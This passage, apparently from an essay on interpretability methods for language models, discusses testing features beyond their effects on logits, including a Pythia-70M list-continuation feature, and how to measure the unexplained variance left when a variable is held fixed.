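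Testing only for effects on the logits can also cause omissions. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps it continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing that led to this feature because they kept only components that affected the logits. Mueller searched again with the feature's own activation as the effect and found a chain of earlier features that respond first to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. A researcher has to make the feature the effect in a separate round of tests to explain how it arises, and she also has to test the chain from beginning to end to explain the logits.

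### How much leftover effect is tolerable

In a real language model, holding a variable fixed while changing everything else will rarely keep a logit difference exactly constant. Woodward's requirement sets no threshold for how much the difference may vary, but the choice of which effect to explain narrows the options. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", and replacing everything except the fixed variable lowers the difference to 1. The replacement changes the size of the difference but not which word has the higher logit.

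- If the effect is which of the two tokens scores higher, the explanation omits nothing here. It would begin to fail if the leftover change exceeded the lead.
- If the effect is a probability, the omission is substantial. With only these two tokens, the probability of "Rome" falls from 88 to 73 per cent. In general, a leftover change of δ multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^{\delta}$, so a change of 0.1 shifts the odds by about a tenth.
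- If the effect is the logit difference itself, the explanation has missed half of its value on this prompt.

Averaging the leftover changes would be a mistake, because a change of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest averages to zero. Squaring them avoids this. If we draw pairs of prompts at random from those that share the variable's value, and D and D′ are the logit differences they produce, then the share of the variance that the variable fails to account for is

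$$\frac{\text{average of } (D' - D)^2}{2 \times \text{variance of } D}.$$

For the pigeon that pecks nine or ten times at red targets, this gives the 0.5 per cent that RED left unexplained.

As in that example, the share depends on the range of cases, so the researcher should choose the prompts and the tolerance before she runs the test. She should also report the worst cases, since a rare but large omission may hardly affect the share. Because (P*) compares explanations, an explanation can still be the best available if it leaves a fifth of the variance unaccounted for, but its author can't claim that the remaining detail is irrelevant.
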